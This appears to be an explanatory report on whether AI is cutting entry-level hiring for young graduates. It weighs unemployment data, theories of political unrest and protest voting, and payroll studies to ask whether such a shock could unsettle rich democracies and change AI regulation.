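# Youth Unemployment Caused by AI: Its Effects on Political Stability and AI Regulation

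## What is being asked, and where youth employment stands

Youth unemployment caused by artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when people starting their working lives cannot find jobs because employers give AI systems the tasks they used to give to beginners. Discussion is mostly about office work, such as programming and customer service. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have argued over whether such losses have begun. Some political scientists and historians have long held that a country with many young people and too little suitable work for them is hard to govern. They now ask whether graduates losing work to AI would unsettle rich democracies too, and how that would affect laws on AI.

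The worry is a chain of four claims: AI cuts entry-level hiring, the cut becomes a grievance shared by a large group of people, the grievance leads to protest or votes, and these change AI policy.

Any of the four claims can be false while the rest are true. Employers may hire fewer beginners for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists still dispute what the payroll records show. Graduates who miss the job they trained for may soon find another, or may blame their university, the government or themselves rather than AI. Angry people often take no political action. And a government facing a crowd of jobless graduates can offer them cheaper student loans, public-sector jobs or an official's resignation instead of a law on AI. This year, a protest movement of young Indians formed after a senior judge likened some of the unemployed to cockroaches. Its main target was leaks of national exams,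 and the education minister resigned (Lichtenberg 2026, *42% of America's recent college grads*).

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each claim a 60% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 13%. The chance that AI policy changes could be much higher, because people act on what they believe about AI and jobs, and mistaken beliefs can still decide votes. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding work and economists who are unsure that they are right.

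"Political instability" here means riots, mass protest that disrupts government, forced changes of government, or armed conflict. It does not include votes for new parties, even if a new party takes a third of the seats in an orderly election and changes the country's politics a great deal.

### The measures, and how a low rate can hide a bad year

The youth unemployment rate is the share of young people working or looking for work who have no job. It usually covers ages 15 to 24, though US statistics start at 16. It excludes students who are not looking for work and people who have given up looking.

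A NEET is a young person not in employment, education or training, whether or not they are looking for a job. The NEET rate is a share of all young people in the age band, while the unemployment rate is a share of those in the labour force, so the two rates can diverge.

Underemployment means holding a job that does not normally require the degree one has. The New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank that tracks recent graduates, decides which jobs require a bachelor's degree from a Labor Department questionnaire on what each occupation demands. (Elsewhere the same word often means working fewer hours than one would like.)

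AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or is already used for. Programmers score high and roofers score low. A high score does not show that anyone has lost a job, since the same software may replace a junior analyst at one firm and help a junior analyst do senior work at another. HCAMag's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, classes 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 as highly exposed, so most young workers worldwide are not in the occupations the argument is about.

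The unemployment rate can fall while graduates' job prospects get worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people finish university in a normal year. Of these, 57 find jobs that need a degree, 38 find jobs that do not, and 5 are still looking, so the unemployment rate is 5%. Office employers then stop hiring beginners. Of the next 100 graduates, 45 find degree jobs, 46 find other jobs, 4 are still looking, and 5 are neither working, studying nor looking for work. The unemployment rate excludes those last 5, so it falls to 4 out of 95, or 4.2%. But the number of graduates in degree jobs has fallen by about a fifth, underemployment among those with jobs has risen from 40% to just over 50%, and the number of NEETs has risen from 5 to 9.

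Real figures also move this way, though less neatly. In June 2026 the American unemployment rate edged down to 4.2%, and NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026) attributed the drop to more than 200,000 unemployed people who stopped looking for work. In August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 5.7 million Americans of all ages wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not looked in the previous four weeks or could not start work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) added graduates in that position to the official count, which raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, a large correction to an official rate of between 5% and 6%.

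Underemployment is also an imperfect measure. A job that needs no degree is not always a bad job, and some graduates take one before moving on to something better. The underemployment rate among recent American graduates was already high before AI chatbots became widespread. It reached a pandemic-era high of 43.4% in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to Lichtenberg. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that the rate has risen only slightly over the last three years. Using "four in ten" as evidence of AI's effect therefore requires a comparison with earlier rates.

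### The latest figures

The ILO publishes the standard worldwide count. Its 2026 youth report estimated that 67 million people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in 2025, a rate of 12.4%, and that 257 million were not in employment, education or training (NEET), according to UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026). The unemployment rate was barely higher than in 2023, when it was 12.3%, the lowest in two decades. The ILO worries more about the NEET rate, which rose from 19.7% to 20% over the same two years, an increase of 9 million people. In a passage quoted by Third World Network, the agency says young people who have dropped out of both work and study are harder to bring back.

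Rich countries had a worse two years than the world average. Donor Platform's *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026* (2026), a summary of the ILO report, reports some of the sharpest rises in youth unemployment in higher-income economies. The regional rates below come from Euronext's *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk*, and the American rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Unemployment Among Youth* (2026) and *Table A-10. Selected unemployment indicators, seasonally adjusted* (2026).

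| Place | Ages | Period | Unemployment rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15–24 | 2025 | 12.4% | 12.3% (2023) |
| Arab States | 15–24 | 2025 | 26.2% | |
| Northern, Southern and Western Europe | 15–24 | 2025 | 15% | |
| North America | 15–24 | 2025 | 9.8% | 8.3% (2023) |
| United States | 16–24 | July 2026 | 9.1% | 10.8% (July 2025) |
| United States | 20–24 | October 2026 | 7.5% | 7.1% (June 2026) |

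The European region includes Britain and most members of the European Union. Comparisons with China need care because its statistics bureau changed how it measures youth unemployment. In 2023 the bureau stopped publishing the unemployment rate for ages 16 to 24 after it reached 21.3%. When it resumed, it excluded students who were looking for work, and the first new figure was 14.9%.

The American youth unemployment rate fell by 1.7 points in the year to July 2026, but it is a poor gauge of how graduates are doing. A quarter of employed Americans aged 16 to 24 work in leisure and hospitality and another 18% in retail, and many are students with summer jobs. If employers stopped hiring junior analysts altogether, the rate might barely change.

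The New York Fed's series is more relevant. It covers people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are no longer enrolled. In June 2026, according to Lichtenberg, 5.7% of them were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, and about 42% were underemployed. In the third quarter, their unemployment rate fell to 5.2% while underemployment rose slightly to 42.5%, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). This matches the pattern in the invented example, though the changes are small enough to be noise.

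The biggest change has been in how graduates' unemployment compares with everyone else's. From 1990, when the series begins, to 2018, recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than the average worker in only eight months. Their rate has been higher in every month since January 2021, and the gap reached a record 1.8 percentage points in April 2025. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

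Poleg notes in *Graduate unemployment* that "all workers" in this comparison means people aged 16 to 65, most of whom have years of experience, so the gap does not measure what a degree is worth. Graduates still do better than other people their age, according to The New York Times. Unemployment among Americans in their early to mid-twenties rose above 16% after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the same article. The rate for ages 20 to 24 is now less than half that.

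Unemployment among graduates varies widely by major. In 2024 New York Fed data, 7.8% of computer engineering graduates and 7% of computer science graduates were unemployed, among the highest rates of any major, compared with 2.1% of nursing graduates and 0.7% of special education graduates. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, but the pattern is equally consistent with AI reducing hiring and with a general slump in technology hiring.

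### Hiring freezes and layoffs

When people imagine machines taking jobs they tend to picture dismissals: a firm buys the software and sends the staff home. Young graduates mostly face something else. Firms keep the people they have and take on fewer new ones. The Economic Policy Institute blames a low rate of hiring across the economy for most of the trouble that young graduates are having, with existing workers holding on to the jobs they have. (The institute does not think AI is the culprit.)

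The job market has thawed only slightly so far. Berger (2026), in *JOLTS Preview (October)*, estimates that in the first ten months of 2026 hiring ran 1.7% above its level in the second half of 2025 and layoffs ran 2.3% below, but still calls it very hard to find a job. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies rose from 4% of all posts in December 2025 to 4.6% in October, led by finance and professional services, both vulnerable to AI. The hiring rate, however, held steady. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), while unemployment fell to 4%. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, interprets that as ordinary monthly noise.

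A hiring freeze, unlike a layoff, leaves no group of dismissed workers. A plant closure has a date, a place, an employer and a list of names, and American law requires larger firms to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers don't have to announce the jobs they decide not to advertise. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate whom NPR interviewed in August, had sent about 450 applications in a year and had 19 interviews but no offer. No firm had dismissed her, and she could not have known which of those employers, if any, had given the work to software.

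People shut out of work by a hiring freeze also lack the protections that workers have built up over a century of layoffs. Unions bargain for their members, and people who have never been hired are seldom members. Severance pay goes to people who leave a job. American unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so graduates with no work record usually cannot claim it. Some other countries, including Britain, pay means-tested benefits to people who have never worked.

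Official US unemployment figures do not separately count the people whom a freeze on graduate hiring would hurt, and they make this group look small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-11. Unemployed people by reason for unemployment* (2026), 3.17 million unemployed people in October 2026 had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 45.2% of the total. Only 778,000, or 11.1%, were new entrants, meaning people looking for their first job ever. A graduate who once waited tables and then left the labour force to study counts as a re-entrant, a category of 2.3 million that also includes parents returning to work.

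It is unclear whether a hiring freeze is politically safer than a wave of layoffs. The young people it shuts out have no employer to picket and no union to call a strike. But they are about the same age, many of them live in the same cities and have similar student debts, and a new class of graduates joins them every summer.

### What AI regulation covers

Such people might want to change several kinds of law. Some are workplace rules. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats software that sorts job applicants or evaluates staff as high-risk and places duties on its makers and users. Others are severe-risk rules, which are aimed at catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their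 safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws stops a firm from replacing a trainee with a program. Here, "restriction" means policy that slows, conditions, taxes or forbids certain uses or the building of AI. A law that prevented or taxed the replacement of trainees would be a restriction. "Enablement" means policy that speeds up adoption through investment, infrastructure or support to firms. "Compensation" means policy that pays for losses, for instance through unemployment insurance or a basic income. Compensation may appeal to a government that wants both the technology and the votes of workers displaced by AI, partly because it need not regulate AI.

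## Four views of what a graduate jobs shock would do to politics

Suppose AI cuts entry-level hiring, and several graduating classes in a row find that the work they trained for is gone. Some writers expect riots or worse. Others expect the anger to affect elections but go no further. Sociologists who study unemployed people often describe a slow retreat from public life. Many economists and investors doubt that AI will cut hiring for long, while the other three groups disagree about whether a grievance leads to action, and to what kind.

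### Unrest: the gap between expecting and getting

Poverty alone is a poor guide to who rebels. *Why Men Rebel*, a 1970 book by the American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, explains this through relative deprivation, the gap between the goods and conditions of life people think they are entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. A graduate who expected $1,200 a week at a bank and earns $600 in a café is relatively deprived, while a colleague on the same pay who never expected more is not. Gurr thought that people adjust badly to such gaps. Brown's notes on the book quote him as saying they are "quick to aspire beyond their social means and quick to anger".

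In 1962, the political scientist James Davies made a related argument about timing. He thought revolutions were most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. People's expectations keep rising for a while after their actual fortunes turn down, so the gap between the two widens quickly. This pattern is called the J-curve because the line for what people get looks like a J tipped over. Students who chose computer science during the hiring boom of 2021 and graduated into a slump fit it well.

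This view fits less well when applied to entire rich countries. The Dupuy Institute's *Why Men Rebel?* (2016) describes data from about 1948 to 1968 in which middle-income countries were the least stable, with trouble coming when their growth stopped. The rich countries in the same data were very stable.

New Geography's *AI is Killing Jobs and Fueling Campus Radicalism* applies the idea to AI. It traces revolutions to Tocqueville's "revolution of rising expectations" and warns of an angry class of degree holders, citing riots in Los Angeles and pro-Palestinian protests on American campuses. These are weak examples because the protesters were angry about immigration raids and the war in Gaza, and the fact that they had degrees doesn't show that jobs were the real reason.

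Gurr never held that grievance alone is enough to cause rebellion. Looking back after forty years, *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011) lists two other things to examine: whether people believe that political action is justified and useful, and how well they are organised compared with the government's ability to repress or channel their anger. Gurr also accepts much of what his critics said. He concedes to the sociologist Charles Tilly that organisation is the immediate source of political action, and says he was mistaken to suggest that people who react violently to injustice are not rational.

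The idea of relative deprivation had fallen into disrepute by the 1980s, after some devastating reviews, but scholars of social movements took it up again in the 1990s, according to Walker and Smith in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*.

### Who has least to lose

Economists who study crime and civil war often start from opportunity-cost theory, which holds that people without work join violence more readily because they give up less by doing so. Anger plays no part in the theory. Someone with a job who spends a month at the barricades loses a month's pay and perhaps the job, while someone without one loses only time. The popular version is that jobless people have nothing to lose, and Wilkins uses almost those words in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode* about the millions whom AI might put out of work.

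Relative deprivation and opportunity-cost theory both suggest that an unemployed graduate is a likely source of unrest, but they make different predictions about other people. They disagree, for example, about whether the café graduate is more likely to join a protest than a man who has been out of work for years in a town whose factory closed before he was born, and who expects nothing better. A month of protest would cost her $2,400 in wages and cost him nothing, so opportunity-cost theory predicts that he is more likely to join. Gurr's theory predicts that she is, because she earns $600 a week less than she expected, while he has about as much as he expected.

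An AI-driven hiring freeze may push more graduates into underemployment than into unemployment, and underemployed people still have wages to lose. If people protest because they have little to lose, underemployment could rise for years without causing much unrest. A public-sector job gives people more to lose by protesting, while a cash benefit that they keep whether or not they protest does not, though neither gives a graduate who wanted to be a lawyer a legal career.

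One can extend the theory to graduates by counting future earnings. An arrest can end a career in law or teaching before it begins, so a student with good prospects has a lot to lose even while earning nothing. AI would remove this deterrent if it eliminated those prospects.

### Elite overproduction and the stress indicator

Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, thinks graduates pose a greater danger than other groups of the same size. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) defines elite overproduction as a society having more elites and would-be elites than positions for them. Some of those who miss out become frustrated and turn radical, and Turchin calls them counter-elites.

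Turchin's essay on AI begins with the fall in the number of horses in the United States, from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. This did not disturb politics because horses have no social power. Men without college degrees fared better than horses when automation reached them, but in his account they lacked leaders from the elite and ended up voting for anti-system politicians rather than organising. AI now threatens people with advanced degrees, who know how to organise and know other people who do.

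He worries most about lawyers, a profession that has produced many revolutionary leaders, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of their reported starting salaries are now around $190,000 and about half are around $60,000. Many lawyers in the lower group owe $160,000 or more for law school. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, but this measures exposure to AI, not how many lawyers would lose work.

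Turchin also has a formula. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed a political stress indicator in 1991 in his work on the English Revolution, and Turchin's 2013 paper modifies it:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- MMP, or mass mobilisation potential, concerns the general population. It is the inverse of the relative wage (workers' pay divided by GDP per head), times the share of people who live in cities, times the share aged 20 to 29.
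- EMP, or elite mobilisation potential, is the inverse of relative elite income (average elite income divided by GDP per head), times the number of elites per government post.
- SFD, or state fiscal distress, is government debt as a share of GDP, times a measure of public distrust in the state.

Only changes in Ψ are meaningful, so each component can start at 1 in a calm country. The invented figures below assume that a graduate jobs shock raises EMP by 30% and does not change the other two components. The last column shows the result of adding the components instead of multiplying them.

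| | MMP | EMP | SFD | Product (Ψ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm country, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calm country, after | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Strained country, before | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Strained country, after | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.12 | 4.4 |

If the components are added, the shock raises Ψ by 0.3 in both countries. Multiplying them gives the same 0.3 rise in the calm country but a rise of 0.72 in the strained one, so the same class of disappointed graduates raises Ψ more than twice as much where wages and public finances are already bad. Multiplication also means that one low component can keep Ψ low. In a country with little debt and a trusted government, where SFD might be 0.2, the shock would leave Ψ at 0.26, far below where the calm country started.

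In Turchin's model, pressures that arrive together compound. If the shock also cuts relative wages by 10% and raises both the debt ratio and public distrust by 10%, Ψ in the calm country reaches 1.3 × 1.11 × 1.21, or about 1.75. If the components were added instead of multiplied, the total would rise by only a fifth. Turchin assumes that they multiply and does not derive it, so much of the alarm comes from that assumption.

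It is also unclear whether AI would raise EMP by 30%. The posts in the formula are government posts, so a hiring freeze at banks and software firms would not change their number. The income term is an average over the whole elite, and new graduates are a small part of that group. If the owners of AI firms count as elites, their gains could raise the average even as junior lawyers' incomes collapsed. EMP would then fall while the counter-elite was forming.

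GDP enters the formula three times, with the odd result that growth reaching hardly anyone raises Ψ. Suppose AI raises GDP by 10% while wages, elite pay, debt and population stay the same. Both inverse income terms rise by 10%, the debt ratio falls by about 9%, and Ψ rises by 10%.

Even if the theory behind it is right, the indicator cannot predict the date of an upheaval. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but its release is nearly impossible to predict. Turchin did, however, use the indicator in 2010 to forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, although instability in the major Western countries had been declining. Statistical tests can check whether such forecasts hold up across many countries.

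Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, thinks the theory fails for America. He accepts that the mechanism works in poor countries that educate people much faster than their economies can use them, and he quotes Samuel Huntington's 1968 line that "alienated university graduates prepare revolutions". But in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, he objects that Turchin sometimes uses "elite" to mean the top 1% and sometimes anyone with a degree. If it means everyone with a degree, American graduates are doing well. The median household income of people with a bachelor's degree was $117,600, against $80,610 for all households, and graduates were no more likely to be underemployed than thirty years earlier. If it means famous novelists and professors, there have always been too many applicants, and nearly all who fail can find other decent work, for example as advertising executives or assistant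 deans.

The complaint about definitions is fair. The reassurance is weaker for AI, because it relies on a steady supply of ordinary office jobs for people whose first plan failed, and those are the jobs AI might replace. The historian Steven Mintz makes a similar point without the formula in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities* (2026), arguing that whether institutions had room for educated people has mattered more in the past than how many of them there were. AI could therefore produce a surplus of graduates even if no more people went to university.

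### Violence without a movement

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, is concerned with attacks by individuals and small groups, which need no mass movement. In a 2026 paper he argues that AI creates three kinds of grievance: over who bears its economic costs, over how states use it or fail to govern it, and over what it does to people's private lives. He says these grievances are made worse by an accountability gap, in which AI systems spread a decision across so many firms and programs that nobody clearly made it. They are also made worse by a "tempo problem", in which AI spreads faster than courts, benefits and labour protections can adapt, so people conclude, often correctly, that the legitimate channels are closed.

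The accountability gap applies fairly well to rejected job applicants, who cannot tell whether software took the job. Veilleux-Lepage thinks that anger without a culprit moves to visible targets, such as AI executives, researchers, local politicians who approve data centres, and the data centres themselves.

He opens with two cases from April 2026. A 20-year-old allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and someone fired 13 rounds into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Neither attack seems to have been about jobs. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written about human extinction, and the note on the councillor's doorstep read "No Data Centers".

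Veilleux-Lepage tests no hypotheses, and he points out that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes while fewer than a handful have allegedly acted on them. He treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for this violence. He also warns that governments will make matters worse if they treat opposition to AI as extremism. A few such attacks would not amount to political instability in the sense of riots or forced changes of government, though they could change what politicians are willing to say about AI.

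In *The Young Jobs Abyss Is the Biggest Risk We Face*, the broadcaster Dylan Ratigan (2026) argues that people become capable of later jobs by doing their first ones. He worries that armies and extremists will use an offer of belonging to recruit those who never get a first job.

### Protest votes

Those who expect protest votes mostly accept Gurr's psychology and think that democracies with working elections give people's anger an outlet. Voting is quick and legal, and it sometimes removes the politicians people are angry with. Gurr himself reports that people seldom rebel against governments that respond with reform.

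In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andy Hall predicts that a real populist backlash will begin in the United States if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He admits that two points is arbitrary. He bases it on recent estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024.

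A graduate hiring freeze would be unlikely to reach that threshold by itself. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a two-point rise in unemployment means 3.4 million more people unemployed. American universities award roughly two million bachelor's degrees a year. If a quarter of each class ended up unemployed, that would add half a million people a year, or about 0.3 points, and many of them would find work within months. A large political effect would therefore require either job losses well beyond beginners or many votes from people who still have jobs.

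Hall has reasons to expect that they would. He cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that recessions swing far more votes than there are people out of work. He also cites Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who attribute this to people judging the economy by others like themselves rather than by national statistics. A jobless graduate has parents, siblings and former classmates, and the parents are more likely to vote than she is.

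Hall also acknowledges that the estimates he uses to link unemployment to votes may not apply to job losses from AI, because they come from periods when unemployment rose as growth fell. In an ordinary recession, the economy shrinks and the rich lose money too. But in the future that AI companies describe, output booms while jobs disappear, and voters would be "furious about being shut out" of the boom.

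Losing status matters here as much as losing money. The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to adjust to AI without mass unemployment, but he thinks the adjustment will hurt because people who lose status suffer more than those who gain it benefit (Fortune, 2026). A lawyer who finds that a program drafts as well as she does may keep her salary and still feel demoted. Cowen thinks this is why AI polls worst among the young, who grew up being told that professional jobs awaited them, and why students have booed commencement speakers such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. If he is right, government payments would do little to reduce the anger.

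An essay in UnHerd (2026) argues that office workers who lose their jobs might unsettle politics more than factory workers did. They would include journalists, lawyers and policy staff, whose work gives governments much of their legitimacy. The author thinks a revolution is unlikely, but expects voters to punish whoever is in office and old coalitions to break up faster than new ones form. The author also predicts an "AI Populism", belonging to neither party, that will set "Humanists" against "Tech Accelerationists". Politicians on the left and right already want to hold back data centres. Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, has called for a moratorium on building them, and Ron DeSantis, Florida's conservative governor, has proposed letting local governments block them.

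The essay also predicted that the Republicans would do badly in the 2026 midterms, and they lost both houses of Congress. This only weakly supports the wider argument, because the essay based its prediction on tariffs and the cost of living.

How voters protest depends on the voting system. Under proportional representation, a new party can win seats with a tenth of the vote. The American system makes that very hard, so voters tend to express their anger in primaries and by turning against the president's party. Either kind of protest can change a country's government without riots.

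Voters might not blame politicians for jobs lost to automation. Leonardo Baccini and colleagues surveyed 3,500 Americans and found them more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when firms move jobs abroad than when automation removes them, according to McGill University (2026). Voters can blame foreign competitors for lost jobs, but may see automation as nobody's fault. AI could be an exception, because its makers are famous, very rich, and have publicly predicted the job losses. But a clear story about AI and jobs requires some agreement about whose jobs are at risk, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely, which may be why public opinion remains unsettled.

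### Withdrawal

In 1931 a group of young researchers went to Marienthal, a small industrial town south of Vienna whose only factory had shut the year before, leaving 1,200 workers without jobs. Austrian socialists had been arguing about whether long unemployment makes people revolutionary or listless, and their leader, Otto Bauer, suggested the study. The resulting book, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal*, found that it made people listless. Despite having more free time, they lost interest in politics and much else.

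On this view, unemployment discourages political action partly by isolating people. A job puts people in daily contact with colleagues, who might mention a meeting or hand them a petition. Unemployed graduates applying for jobs alone at home lack the contacts that strikers have. After enough rejections, they may also decide that they are to blame or that nothing they do makes a difference, which leaves them no reason to march.

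More recent evidence mostly agrees. The sociologist Chaeyoon Lim analysed 20 years of monthly surveys and found that unemployed Americans were less likely than otherwise similar people with jobs to vote, petition, march, write to editors or volunteer, according to an article by Thomas Sander and Robert Putnam that The Society Pages excerpted. But people who take little interest in politics may also be more likely to lose their jobs, so unemployment may not be the cause of the difference.

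*Off to a Bad Start*, a study of German panel data, avoids much of this problem by following the same people over time. Unemployment slowed the growth of political interest in early adulthood but had no effect later in life. People who had been unemployed when young remained less interested and less active in politics in the long run. If the same holds for unemployment caused by AI, a freeze on graduate hiring would affect the people whose political interest unemployment reduces most. Bassoli and Lahusen are more cautious in *Political Participation by the Deprived*. They find it hard to deny that jobless young people are detached from politics, but say the causes are poorly understood.

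Rich countries also have cushions that Marienthal lacked, including an older population. When a reader of Turchin's essay objected that America has too few young people for serious instability, Turchin agreed that the "dangerous" age group had peaked in the late 2010s and was shrinking, though he thinks other drivers matter more. In his formula, a fall in the share of people aged 20 to 29 from 15% to 13% would lower Ψ by 13%.

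Parents also cushion the effects of unemployment. Nearly a third of young people across the European Union live at home to save money, and about 65% do in Croatia, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), which rightly counts this among the signs of strain. But young people whose parents house and feed them are also less desperate than those without that support. Unemployment benefits and public health care help too where they exist, although, as noted, American graduates with no work record seldom qualify for unemployment insurance.

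The evidence for withdrawal is all about averages, but a small minority can cause unrest. If a million graduates lost out to AI and 95% of them withdrew from politics, the remaining 50,000 could still fill a capital's main square. Much of the evidence also concerns people with no job at all, whereas underemployed graduates have co-workers, many of them probably in the same position, and so are not isolated. Joblessness may also feel less like a personal failure when half of one's classmates are looking for work.

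### No lasting shock

In April 2026 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, posted that the stories of AI job losses "are all fake" and forecast a "massive jobs boom". The firm argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that technology has always removed tasks, that people have always found new things to do, and that when workers can produce more, their labour becomes more valuable and firms want more of it. The argument deserves an answer even though the firm profits if people believe it.

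Whether the argument holds in a given trade depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets one junior do the work of two, and the price of that work halves. If customers then buy three times as much, the firm needs 50% more juniors than before. If they buy only one and a half times as much, it needs 25% fewer. Software might well be the first kind of case, since there seems to be no limit to the programs people want. But if AI can do a beginner's whole job, firms will meet the extra demand by using more AI instead of hiring more beginners.

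Others who hold this view say hiring is weak for ordinary reasons. Firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and the supply of graduates has grown for years. Hall, who expects a backlash if AI job losses do arrive, agrees there is little sign of them so far. He also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, who mostly expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly.

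The World Economic Forum's *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market* (2026) adds that in many advanced economies the problem is too few workers, because populations are ageing. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff to retirement every few years will eventually have to train beginners, but it can put this off for quite a while, which hurts a 22-year-old looking for a first job.

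Sceptics also accuse politicians of exaggerating. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes Senator Mark Warner saying that 9% of recent graduates were unemployed. The New York Fed's figure was 5.7% in June. The paper also quotes Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, saying that AI will eviscerate office jobs for people under 30. Voters may believe this warning whatever the payroll records show, because it comes from both a Democratic senator and a right-wing populist.

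a16z denies that AI will cause "economy-wide, permanent unemployment", but it concedes that some roles will shrink, so graduates could still be in trouble. Turchin does not predict permanent unemployment either. He expects people to learn to work alongside the machines in the long run, but he fears the decade or so before they do. *Not the AI Revolution You Are Looking For* (2026), a brief by the consultancy Baron Public Affairs, similarly replies to Andreessen that a productivity revolution and a political one can happen together. Much of the argument therefore depends on what "lasting" means. A ten-year gap is short by the standards of economic history, but it would cover most of the twenties of people who were 22 when it opened.

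### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to a handful of questions, and evidence bears on most of them.

- Is AI the reason for the weak hiring? If interest rates and pandemic over-hiring explain it, entry-level jobs should recover in exposed occupations as well as elsewhere when those causes fade.
- How many people would the shock reach, and for how long? A freeze confined to new graduates may be enough for Turchin's counter-elites but falls well short of Hall's two points of unemployment.
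- What moves people to act, having little to lose or getting less than they expected? Opportunity-cost theory implies that unemployment is the figure to watch, and relative deprivation implies that underemployment matters at least as much.
- Are graduates different? Turchin and Huntington think educated people are especially dangerous when disappointed, while the research on withdrawal suggests that losing work early in life dampens political interest, and it is unclear whether a degree protects against that.
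- Does anger in a rich democracy go to the streets or to the polls? The answer may depend on whether voters believe that changing the government would change anything, which is close to what Veilleux-Lepage means by channels being open or closed.
- Who reacts? The withdrawal argument is about jobless people themselves, and the protest-vote argument relies heavily on their parents and neighbours, so both could be right at once.
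- Whom do people blame? Anger at AI companies may lead to demands for laws on AI, and anger at foreign workers or universities probably won't.

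## Is AI causing the fall in entry-level hiring?

Economists cannot observe what the American economy would have been like without ChatGPT, so they compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot, or firms that use AI with firms that do not. They disagree about what else differs between these groups. Most of their studies find that young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI since 2022, but the studies differ on the size of the loss and how much of it AI caused.

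### The payroll evidence

In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The August 2026 revision follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. Large firms, manufacturing and occupations exposed to AI make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy as a whole.

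Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure exposure to AI using ratings of each occupation's tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues obtained with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A task counts in full if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if that would require extra software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by these scores and split them into fifths. The ratings are for a 2023 model, and AI can do more now, so some occupations in the lower fifths are probably more exposed than their scores suggest.

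Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Suppose exposed occupations had 100 young workers at the start. They now have 89. Had their number grown by 10%, like that of young workers elsewhere, they would have 110. The 21 missing workers are 19% of 110, and this is the employment shortfall. A year earlier it was 15%. (The 13% and 16% that appeared in earlier versions of the paper came from a different calculation, so they do not belong in the same series.)

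This way of counting can exaggerate the loss, because a graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one raises the less exposed count and lowers the exposed one. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in others. By June 2026, the 57 had become about 51 and the 43 about 47, a total of 98. If AI changed which jobs young people got but not how many, then without AI exposed occupations would have had 57% of those 98 workers, or about 56, so the shortfall is about 9%. That probably understates the loss, because employment grew in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11% at ages 35 to 40.

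Older workers show no comparable gap between AI-exposed and other occupations. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the payroll records contain no sign of mass job losses.

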